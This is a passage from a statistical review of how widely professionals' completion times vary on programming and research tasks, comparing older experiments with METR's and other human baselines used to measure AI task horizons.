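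Jørgensen cites a ratio of around 5:1 between the slowest and fastest quarters of a group in Prechelt's data, but Prechelt gives 2 to 3 as the typical range. Jørgensen explains most of the difference in an endnote. The 5:1 is a mean, which a few very large ratios pulled up, and the median is about 2.5:1. He adds that the ratios were lower for activities such as reviewing and understanding code, so the 5:1 probably describes program writing alone. Prechelt had only 23 groups for that type of task, some of them too small for this measure, so the two with ratios above 10 raised the mean considerably. The range of 2 to 3 is therefore the better figure for a typical group.

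Jørgensen also reanalysed the Grant and Sackman experiment, comparing only people who had used the same language under the same conditions. In these groups of four or five, the slowest person took on average about 4 times as long as the fastest for coding and debugging combined. This ratio is much smaller than the original ones and corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.6. Part of the reduction comes from adding the two times, since the person with the worst luck in coding may not have the worst luck in debugging.

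Working developers' experience suggests a similar spread. Jørgensen asked 74 developers to imagine seven colleagues doing the same task, with the middle one taking 40 hours. On average, they thought the most productive colleague would be 4.27 times as productive as the least productive. If times are lognormal, a σ of 0.54 would typically produce that ratio between the slowest and fastest of seven people.

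#### Shapes and mechanisms

Jørgensen compared six possible shapes: the normal, lognormal, exponential and Weibull distributions, a pure power law, and a power law with an exponential cutoff. The normal distribution has the thinnest tail and the pure power law the thickest. The cutoff makes the far end of a power law's tail drop off faster, and the Weibull is a flexible family that can skew either way. Under a power law that follows the 80/20 rule, the most productive fifth of developers would do 80% of the work. In Jørgensen's data, they would do about 40% if everyone worked the same hours.

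Jørgensen chose the lognormal as the best fit for ten tasks, the power law with a cutoff for another ten, and the pure power law only for the task that 15 people had solved. On six of the ten tasks where he chose the power law with a cutoff, the data could not separate the leading shapes. He broke these ties by choosing the shape he considered less flexible, and he had classed the lognormal as more flexible. In data set B, which had 494 people on every task, the lognormal was the best fit on nine of the ten tasks without a tie-break. Set B should count for most, because samples of 16 or 20 people give little information about the far tail.

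One possible explanation for a lognormal shape is that productive developers get more interesting work and more chances to learn, so their lead grows over the years. Another is that skill, motivation and other factors multiply each other's effects. To compare these explanations, Jørgensen split sets A and B into four groups by experience. If leads grow over time, the most experienced group should vary the most.

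He found no such pattern. In set A, the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity was 2.5 in the least experienced group and 1.8 in the most experienced. In set B, the ratios were 3.1 and 2.6. The coefficient of variation did rise in the most experienced group of set B, from about 0.4 to 0.58, but a few people with extreme productivity could account for that. More experienced developers were not faster either. The correlation between experience and productivity was −0.22 in set A, which could easily be chance, and −0.27 in set B.

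Jørgensen therefore prefers the explanation in which factors multiply. His evidence against growing leads is weaker than it looks, because he compared different people rather than following the same people over the years. If the best programmers become managers, the experienced group will lack the people whose leads grew most. The groups in set A were also small, with only five people each.

### Why separating skill from luck takes several tasks

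If each person does one task once, we can't distinguish slow people from unlucky ones, so no analysis can divide σ between person and occasion. A second task makes this possible because a person's two log times share the person term but have different occasion terms. If σ is the same on both tasks, the correlation between the log times across people is the share of the variance due to the person. A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance comes from lasting differences between people. If the correlation is zero, an employer can't use someone's time on one task to predict their time on the next.

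Everyone has to do the same tasks, or differences in task difficulty get counted as differences between people. Having people repeat one task doesn't work, because they remember the solution. Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues warn in *Mastering Variation in Human Studies* that aggregating results over tasks or participants can lead researchers to overrate or underrate performance on a single task.

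The person's share also determines how well one fast time predicts the next. If the share is half, the best guess is that half of a person's lead, on a log scale, will carry over to the next task. We should therefore expect someone who finished one task in half the typical time to work about 1.4 times as fast as average on the next. If the lead is averaged over four tasks, 80% of it should carry over, and if it is averaged over ten, 91% should.

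### Ten programs by the same 494 people

Data set B comes from the Personal Software Process, a course in which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute taught developers to record their working time and defects. The institute's slides, *Inferring Causality with Data from Personal Software Process* (2018), list 31,140 programs that took about 124,000 hours, an average of about 4 hours each. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), Bill Nichols used these records to find out whether the same people are always fast. He studied the 494 students who wrote in C and completed all ten exercises. The exercises were mostly line counting and statistical calculations, and each program had to pass a fixed set of tests.

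On single exercises, the slowest person took as much as 21 or 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten exercises, the ratio was 17. Nichols attributes most of the range to a few very slow performances, and the middle half of the group differed by only about a factor of 2.

Nichols then ranked all 494 students on each exercise. A student's best and worst ranks were on average 249 places apart, about half the field. The same students were seldom best or worst. At least once, 482 students beat the average time, and 415 were slower than average at least once. Nichols concluded that about half the variation in effort was within the same person and the other half was between people.

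Jørgensen fitted the task, person and occasion model to the same records and got a smaller share for the occasion. The variance of log productivity was 0.22 between people and 0.13 within them, so the occasion accounted for 37% of their sum. In the Norwegian data, the occasion's share was 36%.

The two analyses are closer than "half" and "37%" suggest. Nichols reports that a typical student's times, relative to the group average, had a coefficient of variation of 42%. If the times are lognormal, that corresponds to a log variance of about 0.16, which is 46% of Jørgensen's total log variance. The remaining difference may come from the choice of scale, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of very slow runs.

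It makes little practical difference whether the person accounts for half the variance or for the share in Jørgensen's analysis. Someone one standard deviation faster than average works 1.53 times as fast as average with the first share and 1.60 times as fast with the second. The total variance in his analysis corresponds to a σ of 0.59, almost the same as in the worked example.

Jørgensen understates the lasting differences between developers when he removes the variation between occasions from his coefficient of variation. He cuts 0.55 by 36% and gets 0.35, but the 36% is a share of the variance, and the coefficient is based on the standard deviation. He should have multiplied 0.55 by the square root of 0.64, which gives 0.44.

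The model also accounts for the extreme ratios in Nichols's data. Among 494 people with a σ of 0.59, the slowest would typically take about 35 times as long as the fastest on one exercise. Over ten exercises, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the expected ratio falls to about 18 with Jørgensen's shares or 14 with an even split. The observed ratio of 17 is compatible with both.

#### How much of the 10x programmer remains

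Nichols challenges the 10x claim in *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), and in his blog post he goes further, calling individual measurements mostly noise. That is fair for a single exercise. Jørgensen's shares imply that even after ten exercises, someone ranked exactly in the middle of the group could plausibly belong anywhere between about the 32nd and 68th percentiles.

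Even so, with the same shares, a person at the 95th percentile of speed works 4.7 times as fast as one at the 5th once luck has averaged out. Nichols is right that studies of a single task exaggerate differences in skill, but the lasting differences in his own data are still large enough that most employers would care about them.

The data could overstate or understate these differences. Students recorded their own times, and the 494 were a small part of the roughly 3,800 who took the course, many of whom used other languages or did not finish. Accounts of the students' experience also differ. Nichols writes that half had less than a year, while Jørgensen gives a median of four years.

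According to the institute's slides, the course introduced measurement in the first three programs, estimating and planning in the next three, and quality management and design in the last four. Some students presumably adapted to each new method faster than others. In the model, these differences count as occasion variation, so the within-person share includes them as well as the effects of good and bad days.

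### Cycle times in ordinary workplaces

Developers rarely do the same task outside experiments and courses. In *No Silver Bullets*, Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025) studied 11,398 contributors at 216 organisations during 2022. They measured cycle time, which is the time from the opening of a ticket (a recorded request for a piece of work) to its closing. They took each person's median for each month, which gave them 55,619 observations.

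Cycle time is elapsed time, not working time, so it includes nights, weekends and days spent waiting for a colleague's review. A two-hour fix that waits a week for approval has a cycle time of more than a week. The median cycle time was 13 days.

Flournoy and colleagues found lasting differences between people, but even more variation from month to month. Within an organisation, someone one standard deviation slower than average had cycle times about 1.9 times as long. Their estimates imply that these lasting differences made up only about a quarter of the variance in log cycle times in a typical organisation. The tickets were all different, so the other three quarters include differences between tasks as well as between occasions. The results therefore don't show that people perform less consistently at work than on a course.

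They modelled the times with a Weibull distribution, a standard choice for the time until an event. It fit well, but they did not compare it with a lognormal, so the fit is not evidence against a lognormal distribution of working times.

Their results for defect tickets, which are requests to fix bugs, show how easily the type of work can be mistaken for a difference between people. People who had more defect tickets over the year tended to have longer cycle times, but a given person's cycle time tended to be shorter in months when they had an unusually large share of defect tickets. Flournoy and colleagues suggest that some people may regularly get the hardest bugs, while an occasional month of bug fixing may consist of many small repairs instead of larger projects.

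A similar problem affects a 12-year record of almost 200 programmers at one company, which Jørgensen cites. The most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks, and one person completed 8.3%. But not everyone worked on the system full time, and their tasks differed, so these figures can't show how much faster the top programmers were.

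## Spread among professionals timed as baselines for AI agents

METR's baselines are a large recent set of times for professionals, and they vary more than the times in most of the older experiments. Their σ of 0.78 means that the slower half of a group typically takes 2.9 times as long as the faster half, compared with about 2 times in Prechelt's data. But METR collected these times to measure the length of tasks, and several of its choices affect how well the figure reflects differences between people.

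### METR's baseliners and their incentives

Kwa and colleagues timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and the software engineers had more than the others. Most of the useful times come from HCAST, a collection of tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours and cover these three fields and general reasoning. METR tried to give people tasks that suited their skills.

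The baseliners worked on Vivaria, the same platform that runs the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating. It paid a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other baseliners, so the times come from people with an incentive to work quickly.

METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. It discarded failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts at tasks outside the set it was using.

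The payment scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early, because they could often earn more by moving on to another task. Some stopped working on tasks that seemed well within their abilities. METR paid for up to 8 hours per task, yet the baseliners' success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, largely because of the incentives.

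Instructions and submission took up much of the time on short tasks. In the 50 recordings that METR reviewed, the baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to set up port forwarding, even though METR had designed the tasks to need little background knowledge. Someone who had used port forwarding the week before would have saved that time without being a faster worker in general.

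METR's other tasks add little to the estimate of the spread. Its own employees did the shortest ones, which take seconds, and succeeded in 236 of 249 timed attempts. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, everyone had a fixed 8 hours to get the best score they could, so there are no completion times to compare.

### How METR estimated σ

In its March note, METR estimated σ from how far the times of successful attempts at a task lie from their geometric mean. If two people take 30 and 90 minutes on one task, and three others take 100, 150 and 400 minutes on another, the geometric means are 52 and 182 minutes. On a log scale, the first two times are 0.55 below and 0.55 above their mean, and the other three are 0.60 below, 0.19 below and 0.79 above theirs. The squares of these five deviations add up to 1.62.

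Dividing the sum of squared log deviations by 3 gives a variance of 0.54 and a σ of 0.73. The divisor is 3, not 5, because the calculation has already used the five times to estimate two task lengths. Dividing by 5 would give a σ of 0.57, which is too low because times tend to lie closer to their own group's geometric mean than to the true task length. METR's note doesn't specify the divisor, but with four runs per task the choice changes σ by only about 15%.

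METR's January note provides a check on the σ of 0.78. In it, METR reports that the average task length would be about 25% higher if it used the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean. With lognormal times and n runs per task, the expected ratio of the two means is exp[(σ²/2)(1 − 1/n)]. For a σ of 0.78 and four runs, the increase is 26%, so the two notes agree well.

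Chance error in σ is probably small too. The 286 successes in the 2025 paper cover about 76 tasks, which leaves about 210 independent comparisons and an error of roughly 5%. The newer suite has more HCAST tasks. Any serious error in the 0.78 estimate is more likely to come from who attempted the tasks and which attempts METR counted.

Noise of this size also affects the results for AI. METR's rough correction for it would lower the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in its March data, by 25–40%, though this estimate is very uncertain.

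### Person, occasion and fit to the task

METR's σ combines lasting differences in speed between people, luck on the day and how well each person's skills fit the task. Nichols and Jørgensen separated out the lasting differences in the course data, but nobody can do the same with METR's data because METR gave different tasks to different people, partly according to their skills. A cybersecurity expert who looks fast may have had tasks that were easy for an expert, and nobody can tell from the times how the same person would have done on a machine learning task.

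In the two analyses of the course data, lasting differences made up between half and 63% of the variance. If the same were true of METR's baseliners, the standard deviation of those differences would be 0.55 to 0.62, and someone one standard deviation faster than average would work 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast. These estimates are probably too high, because fit to the task should matter more in a suite that covers three professions than in a course where everyone wrote similar programs in C.

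How well someone's background fits a task can greatly affect how long they take. When Kwa and colleagues asked outside contractors to resolve issues in METR's code, some did not know what DVC (a tool for managing data) was, or had to look up a statistical method again. One issue, which required only simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes.

### Possible biases in the estimate

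The largest uncertainty comes from counting only successful attempts. If the people who fail are mostly those who would have been slowest, leaving them out removes the slow end of the distribution and makes σ too low. In the extreme case, the missing 38% of attempts would all have been slower than the successful ones on the same task. The standard deviation of the remaining log times would then be about two thirds of the full value, so an observed σ of 0.78 would mean a true σ of about 1.2.

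The actual bias is probably much smaller, because someone who guesses after ten minutes or gets bored isn't necessarily slow. If failure were unrelated to speed, leaving out failures would not change σ. The true σ is presumably between 0.78 and 1.2, and the published figures don't narrow that range much.

The 8-hour limit on pay has a similar effect on long tasks. With a σ of 0.78, fewer than 1% of people would need more than 8 hours for a task that typically takes one hour, but about 36% would for a task that typically takes six. If many of them stop when the pay stops, the measured variation on the longest tasks will be too small. This and the small number of baselines on long tasks are reasons to give little weight to METR's finding that σ does not clearly change with task length.

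A single σ for all tasks can also hide large differences between types of work. If half the tasks had a σ of 0.5 and the other half a σ of 0.98, the pooled σ would still be 0.78, but the slow/fast ratio would be 2.0 on the first half and 3.8 on the second. Prechelt found differences of this kind between writing programs and answering questions about code. METR's suite includes both looking up a fact on Wikipedia and fixing a subtle bug in a machine learning library, and it would be surprising if people varied equally on both.

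METR's model also assumes the errors are independent. In practice, one person can baseline many tasks, so a fast baseliner may shorten the measured length of every task they do. The model would treat that person's speed as a property of the tasks.

### Old and new spreads on one scale

Assuming lognormal times, the table converts each σ into a slow/fast ratio for halves and two figures for pairs of randomly chosen people. The fourth column shows how many times longer the slower person in a pair typically takes, and the last column shows how often that ratio is more than 3.

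| Group | σ | 75th ÷ 25th percentile | Slower ÷ faster of two people | Pairs more than a factor of 3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prechelt's typical group | 0.47 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Jørgensen's 21 tasks | 0.51 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 494 people on the programming course | 0.59 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 19% |
| METR's baseliners | 0.78 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 32% |

When two people do the same task, the slower one typically takes 1.6 times as long as the faster one in Prechelt's older data and 2.1 times as long among METR's baseliners, a modest difference. The data sets differ more in how often the slower person takes at least 3 times as long, which happens in about one pair in three at METR but only one in ten in Prechelt's groups.

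#### Reasons for the larger spread at METR

Students on a course have recently learned the same language and methods, often from the same teacher. METR's baseliners had had different careers, and the suite includes many tools that some of them would have known well and others hardly at all. A further source of variation with a standard deviation of 0.51 would raise the course's σ of 0.59 to 0.78. Differences in familiarity with the tools would add that much variation if they typically changed a person's time by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, which seems quite plausible given how much time the baseliners spent looking things up.

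METR's baseliners had to reach a set score, which may have added to the spread in their times, while many of Prechelt's participants could hand in poor work and stop. This requirement can't explain the difference in spread from the course, where programs also had to pass tests.

Being a professional doesn't seem to be the main reason. DeMarco and Lister's 166 developers were also professionals, and the ratio between their slower and faster halves was only 1.9. They did a single task at their normal workplaces, presumably with tools they used every day. The comparison is only suggestive, since the studies are forty years apart and DeMarco and Lister's slowest developers never finished.

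METR selected well-qualified people, tried to give them suitable tasks, paid them to be quick and excluded failed attempts, all of which should have reduced the spread. The times still varied more than in the older experiments, so unfamiliar work probably does make people's times differ more.

### Four tasks mistaken for one

Kwa and colleagues also tested the time labels in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects, by having people resolve some of the issues. Four issues labelled as taking less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Each time is for a different issue, so the spread doesn't measure how much people differ on the same task.

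Read that way, the times would give a ratio of more than 10 between slowest and fastest and a σ of 1.07. But some of the variation must come from differences between the issues, which share only a broad label, and one time per issue isn't enough to tell how much. The test does suggest that the labels underestimate how long outsiders take. The annotators imagined an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's baseliners had no such preparation.

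### Many developers on the same task

Trials of AI coding assistants come closer to the older experiments, because many people do the same task. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, add features to a Java web application for finding recipes. They ran the trial in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common.

In the first task, one group had AI assistants and the other did not. New participants then extended the resulting programs, all without AI. This second task is more useful for measuring the spread. The 39 participants who extended code written with AI help took a median of 136 minutes, and the 33 who extended code written without it took a median of 173 minutes. The difference could easily be due to chance.

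Borg and colleagues do not report σ, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 95% confidence intervals for the two medians are 106–180 and 118–210 minutes. Groups of this size would be expected to give intervals this wide if σ were about 0.7 in each. With that σ, the slowest person would typically take about 10 hours in the larger group and 12 in the smaller one. One person in the larger group actually took 13 hours, and one in the smaller group took 12.

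A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ratio of 2.6 between the slower and faster halves, which is closer to METR's 2.9 than to Prechelt's 2. The participants were mostly professional developers doing nearly the same task, so a large spread doesn't require a mix of very different tasks. Familiarity probably still played a part. Across both phases, participants left 28 comments about how well they knew the programming tools and 25 about trouble getting the project to run. Many participants were experienced developers whose main language was not Java.

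#### Interruptions and different standards of finished work

The times from this trial are much less precise than METR's. The clock ran from when participants got access to the code until they submitted it, and about half did not finish in one sitting. Borg and colleagues asked those who took breaks how long they had really worked, and replaced 67 recorded times with estimates to the nearest half hour. They also removed 11 recorded times of more than 16 hours as unreasonable. These were probably mostly elapsed time rather than working time, but a few could have been genuinely slow runs.

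On the second task, people who took breaks needed about 2.7 times as long as those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 5.2. If half the group took breaks, a difference that large would account for about half the variance in log times. Not all of the difference is due to the breaks, because slow work also leads to breaks. Someone who needs six hours is far more likely to stop for lunch than someone who needs one.

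The 13-hour time also depends on what counts as finished. This developer, who had last used Java many years earlier, needed 2 to 4 hours to pass the acceptance tests and then another 8 to 12 to improve the code. Borg and colleagues left out a further 12 to 16 hours spent studying the technology, which would bring the total to more than 24 hours. Under METR's rule, which stops the clock when the solution reaches the required score, the developer would have taken about 3 hours, a fairly ordinary time.

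The tasks also differed slightly, because the 75 people who completed the second task started from 51 different versions of the application, some probably easier to extend than others. Only about a third of the people assigned to that task submitted a working solution, so this trial also lacks many people who would have struggled.

#### Keeping people with and without AI apart

On the first task, the spread between people has to be measured separately for those with and without AI, because pooling the groups adds variation that comes from the tools. The median time was 30.7% lower with AI. If σ were 0.7 within each group, pooling them would raise it only to about 0.72. But Borg and colleagues estimate a reduction of 55.9% among habitual AI users. Pooling equal numbers of these users and people without AI would raise σ to 0.81 and the ratio between the slower and faster halves from 2.6 to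 3.0.

Borg and colleagues put people who preferred working with AI into the AI group, which ended up with more Java beginners, so the groups differed in experience as well as tools. The randomised comparison was in the second task, where nobody used AI.

Large differences between people also make such trials hard to interpret. Borg and colleagues describe an experiment at Google with 96 developers, in which AI features made developers 21% faster on average at a C++ task. The effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for skill and familiarity with the task. If σ is 0.7, the typical times of two groups of 48 people with no real difference between them will differ by more than 10% about half the time.

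### Security professionals

Cybersecurity tasks may produce an especially large spread, because finding a weakness often depends on trying the right idea, but there is little direct evidence. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) lists times for five capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The average time per challenge ranged from 50 minutes to almost 8 hours. On three challenges the standard deviation was larger than the mean, and on a fourth the two were nearly equal. If the times are lognormal, σ was between 0.5 and 1.0.

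The people ranged from beginners to experts, but even among those of intermediate level, the standard deviation of their times was larger than the mean on four of the five challenges. The groups were very small, some with only one person, so a single unusually slow attempt could account for much of this spread.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, has applied METR's method to offensive security, the skills needed to attack computer systems. Peters (2025) explains in *extending cyber task horizons* that the human times in an earlier version of this work relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates. All the data on longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, which represent only a small part of real offensive work. The 2026 study added ten professional security experts and used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety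 researchers find*.

Ten experts can improve the estimates of task length considerably, but they can't reveal much about how widely people's times vary across so many tasks. Comparing times requires at least two people to finish the same task, so covering all 291 tasks would take an average of 58 completed tasks per expert, many of them hours long. In its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, Lyptus Research also promised to match tasks to each person's skills. This makes sense for measuring how long a task takes someone qualified to do it, but the times will tend to leave out the slow runs of competent people working outside their specialty.

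## Research tasks with a fixed time limit, where results vary instead of times

Many research tasks have no definite end point, so they have no clear completion time to measure. Someone speeding up a training script could stop after an hour with a 10% improvement or continue for a week and get 40%. Two people who stop at different times may differ in patience or standards rather than speed. Evaluators therefore usually give everyone the same time limit and compare the results. Differences between people then appear in their scores, much as they appeared in the number of defects found in Prechelt's code reviews.

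### Score curves

In a July note on measuring AI ability, METR (2026) describes each person or agent by a curve of score against time or money spent. The curve shows the score reached in a fixed time or the time needed to reach a fixed score. On a task with a single right answer, the curve jumps from failure to success at the completion time. On an open-ended task, it often rises quickly, then flattens as the easy improvements run out.

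The steepness of the curve determines how much a difference in speed affects the score. Suppose everyone follows the same curve, each at their own speed v, and every doubling of working time adds b points:

score = a + b · log₂(v · t)

The standard deviation of scores at any fixed time is then b × σ / ln 2, where b is the number of points gained per doubling of time and σ is the spread of the log times people would need to reach a given score. With METR's σ of 0.78, the standard deviation is 11 points if b is 10 but about 2 points if b is 2, although people differ just as much in speed. So a narrow range of scores after eight hours is not evidence that people work at similar speeds.

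### The seven problems in RE-Bench

Kwa and colleagues list seven machine learning problems in METR's RE-Bench, although their appendix on human attempts refers to six. Three of the scores use loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Problem | What people had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster without changing its behaviour | Log of the running time |
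| Optimize a kernel | Write fast graphics-processor code for computing running totals | Log of the running time |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose internal word representations are in the wrong order | Log of (loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling law experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for one at least 50 times as large | Loss plus prediction error |
| Restricted architecture | Build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | Log of (loss − 1.5) |
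| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Turn a small, old language model into a good chatbot | Win rate against two other versions |
| Rust contest problems | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 problems solved |

These scores are in different units, so nobody can pool them directly the way METR pooled log times. Even within one problem, the spread in scores depends on the scale. On the log scale for loss, going from 3.5 to 2.5 counts as much as going from 2.5 to 2.0, because both halve the distance to 1.5. Someone who made the last, difficult improvements looks much further ahead on this scale than on the raw loss.

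The people came from the same pool as METR's other baseliners and had the same incentives, but METR gave them an eight-hour limit instead of a target score and let them use AI tools.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, puts leading AI models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the professionals over eight hours, so most of the professionals did better than these models but a substantial minority did worse. Percentiles only rank the results, so they don't show how much better the best person was than the median.

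### The eight-hour label

For most tasks, METR measures how long people take to reach a set score. For RE-Bench, it instead fixes the time, labeling every problem as eight hours long and setting the pass mark at the average score of the human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours.

If about half of the people reach the pass mark within eight hours, the median time to reach it is about eight hours, so the label is a fair estimate of the typical time even though METR timed nobody to that score. But a few scores close to zero can pull the average, and therefore the pass mark, below the median score. More than half of the people then pass, and the typical time is below eight hours. Kwa and colleagues warn that the AI tools may have raised the human scores, in which case someone working without them would typically need more than eight hours.

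Using only runs of seven to nine hours also leaves out anyone who stopped early. This makes the pass mark too high for the group as a whole if those people were stuck, and too low if they stopped because they were satisfied with a good result.

The label doesn't measure how much people differ in speed. Someone who passed the mark after two hours and kept improving gets the same eight hours as someone who passed it in the last ten minutes. If the runs were spread evenly between seven and nine hours and an analyst mistook their lengths for completion times, σ would be only about 0.07. That would be a tenth of METR's usual figure and would reflect only the time limit.

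*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build other AI agents, also compares scores under a time limit. Two people attempted each task with an AI coding assistant and a soft limit of four hours. The AI system scored below the stronger person on most tasks, but at or below both people on three. Whether it beats "a human" can therefore depend on which person it is compared with. The difference between the two people's scores also partly reflects how well each used the assistant.

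### Turning scores back into times

If evaluators record scores throughout a run, they can use the time each person took to first reach a certain score as a kind of completion time. In an invented example, five researchers have eight hours to speed up a program. The table shows their final improvements and when they first reached three targets.

| Researcher | Final improvement | Reached 20% | Reached 35% | Reached 50% |
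|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | never |
| B | 60% | 4 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| C | 40% | 3 hours | 7 hours | never |
| D | 30% | 6 hours | never | never |
| E | 0% | never | never | never |

The average final improvement is 35%, so METR's method would set the pass mark there and label the task as eight hours long. The three people who passed took 3, 5 and 7 hours.

Who looks faster also depends on the target score. A reached 20% long before B, but only B reached 50%. METR notes that the ratio between two times is the same at every score only if one curve is the other stretched along the time axis. A's and B's curves cross, so the difference in their speed can't be expressed as a single number.

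#### People who never reach the target

D and E had not reached the 35% target after eight hours. Leaving them out gives a geometric mean of 4.7 hours and a σ of 0.43, but these figures describe only the people who reached the target. Counting D and E as taking eight hours each raises the geometric mean to 5.8 hours, which is still too low because both needed longer than that.

The median is more robust. Three of the five people reached 35% within the limit, so the median is 7 hours, however long D and E would have taken. Only one person reached 50%, so we know only that the median for that level exceeds 8 hours.

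Statisticians call such incomplete times censored. The usual solution is to choose the distribution that makes all the observations most likely, including the fact that some people had not finished by the limit. The quantity to maximise is

f(3) · f(5) · f(7) · [1 − F(8)]²

where f is the height of the distribution's curve at a given time, and F(8) is the share of people who finish within eight hours. Fitting a lognormal this way gives a typical time of about 6.8 hours and a σ of about 0.56, both clearly higher than the figures without D and E.

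This fit is based on far too few people to trust, only five, and it depends on the part of the distribution that nobody observed. It also assumes that everyone would eventually succeed. That is plausible for D, who had reached 30% and was still improving, but E had made no progress and might have needed ten hours, a month or help from a colleague.

#### Different goals and lucky measurements

Even a complete set of such times would differ somewhat from completion times. People who want the best possible score in eight hours may spend the first three building tools that help later, as B perhaps did. Someone who needs only a 20% improvement would probably try a quick fix first. METR similarly notes that a person may choose a different strategy for a day's work than for a week's. The first day of a week-long attempt is therefore not a substitute for a one-day attempt.

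Noise is another problem, because a lucky measurement can make someone appear to reach a target early. In its July study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR (2026) kept a running record of AI agents' best results. When it measured the solutions again, the apparent progress of two of the six models disappeared. The same could happen to a person who tries many variants and keeps the one with the best score.

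### The 24 experts in TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well people and AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They recruited 24 experts for eight machine learning research tasks, with at least two on each task and three on average. The experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field.

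The experts described each experiment in words instead of writing code, and the same AI coding agent carried it out for everyone. This removes most of the effect of differences in programming skill, which probably account for much of the spread in ordinary software tasks. The experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

TasteVal measures experimental compute, not working hours. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the clock ran only while the processor was busy, so time spent thinking between experiments didn't count. If one researcher needs 10 processor-hours to reach a score and another needs 20, the first counts as twice as efficient, even if they spent far longer thinking.

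The median expert worked for 67 hours. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, at $119 an hour, which implies a mean of roughly 75 hours. The usual long tail of slow runs would raise the mean above the median, but the pay may also include the preparatory reading. These hours don't measure how fast anyone reached a result, because the rules required everyone to use the whole compute budget. There was also a 120-hour limit, but no expert reached it.

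#### Differences between the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn report large variance in the experts' performance but don't publish individual scores for each task. Their chart pools all eight tasks and shows only the range from the 30th to the 70th percentile, so it can't provide a figure comparable to σ. They compare AI with only the best human attempt on each task, so about two thirds of the attempts don't affect the human standard.

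The strongest experts reportedly began by measuring how much the result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. This would have kept them from building on lucky results.

Familiarity with the set-up also mattered. An automatic monitor rejected experiment descriptions that were too vague or otherwise broke the rules. It rejected a 69% smaller share in the last 10 processor-hours than in the first 10. Rejections used no compute, but rewriting the descriptions took time, so learning the system added to the experts' working hours without directly making them look less efficient.

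#### Comparing two runs by compute

Because some runs never reach a given target, Jaffe and Sherburn compare two runs at the weaker one's final score. They count the compute the stronger run used until it first reached that score, and the weaker run's whole budget.

This gives a ratio even when the final scores are far apart, but it can exaggerate the difference. Suppose the weaker run stops improving after 25 hours, and the stronger run reaches the same score after 20. The ratio is 40 to 20, or 2, although the actual times differ only by a factor of 1.25. Such plateaus seem to be common, at least among AI models. Only 43% of the runs by Fable 5.1, one of the best models in the test, improved after 30 hours.

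A large difference in compute efficiency can also go with a small difference in results. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert attempts, but its final improvement over a naive solution was only 14% larger. Two experts whose efficiency differs by a factor of two could likewise get almost the same score.

### Research that takes more than a day

Repeated human timings of longer research tasks are rare. According to METR, most benchmarks for AI research and development either have no human baseline or report only the score people reached after 8 or 40 hours. In METR's own suite, the share of tasks of eight hours or more with measured human times fell from 6 of 14 in the earlier version to 5 of 31 in the January version. If any of those five come from RE-Bench, their times are time limits rather than measurements of how long people took.

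Retrospective estimates are a poor substitute for measured times. METR asked two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun how long they had spent on six of their improvements. They recalled between 5 and 40 hours for each, about 140 hours in total. The improvements were different pieces of work, so this range doesn't show how much people differ on the same task.

The interviews show why research times are hard to define. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process, and about 10 minutes on the latest one. The same person estimated spending another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over 18 records, that would add about 28 hours to each, more than the roughly 24 hours that the two contributors reported on average for the six improvements.

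Evaluators also cannot reliably work out the hours spent from the finished product. METR had a language model estimate the effort behind the same six improvements from the code and the discussion around it. The contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's. For one small change, the model estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor remembered spending 40 on reading and experiments.

Cost is a major obstacle to better estimates. At TasteVal's average of $9,123 per attempt, having three people do each of 25 tasks would cost about $680,000. Even if everyone reached a common target, the estimate of σ would have an error of about 10%.

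## Arithmetic mean, median and geometric mean of several times

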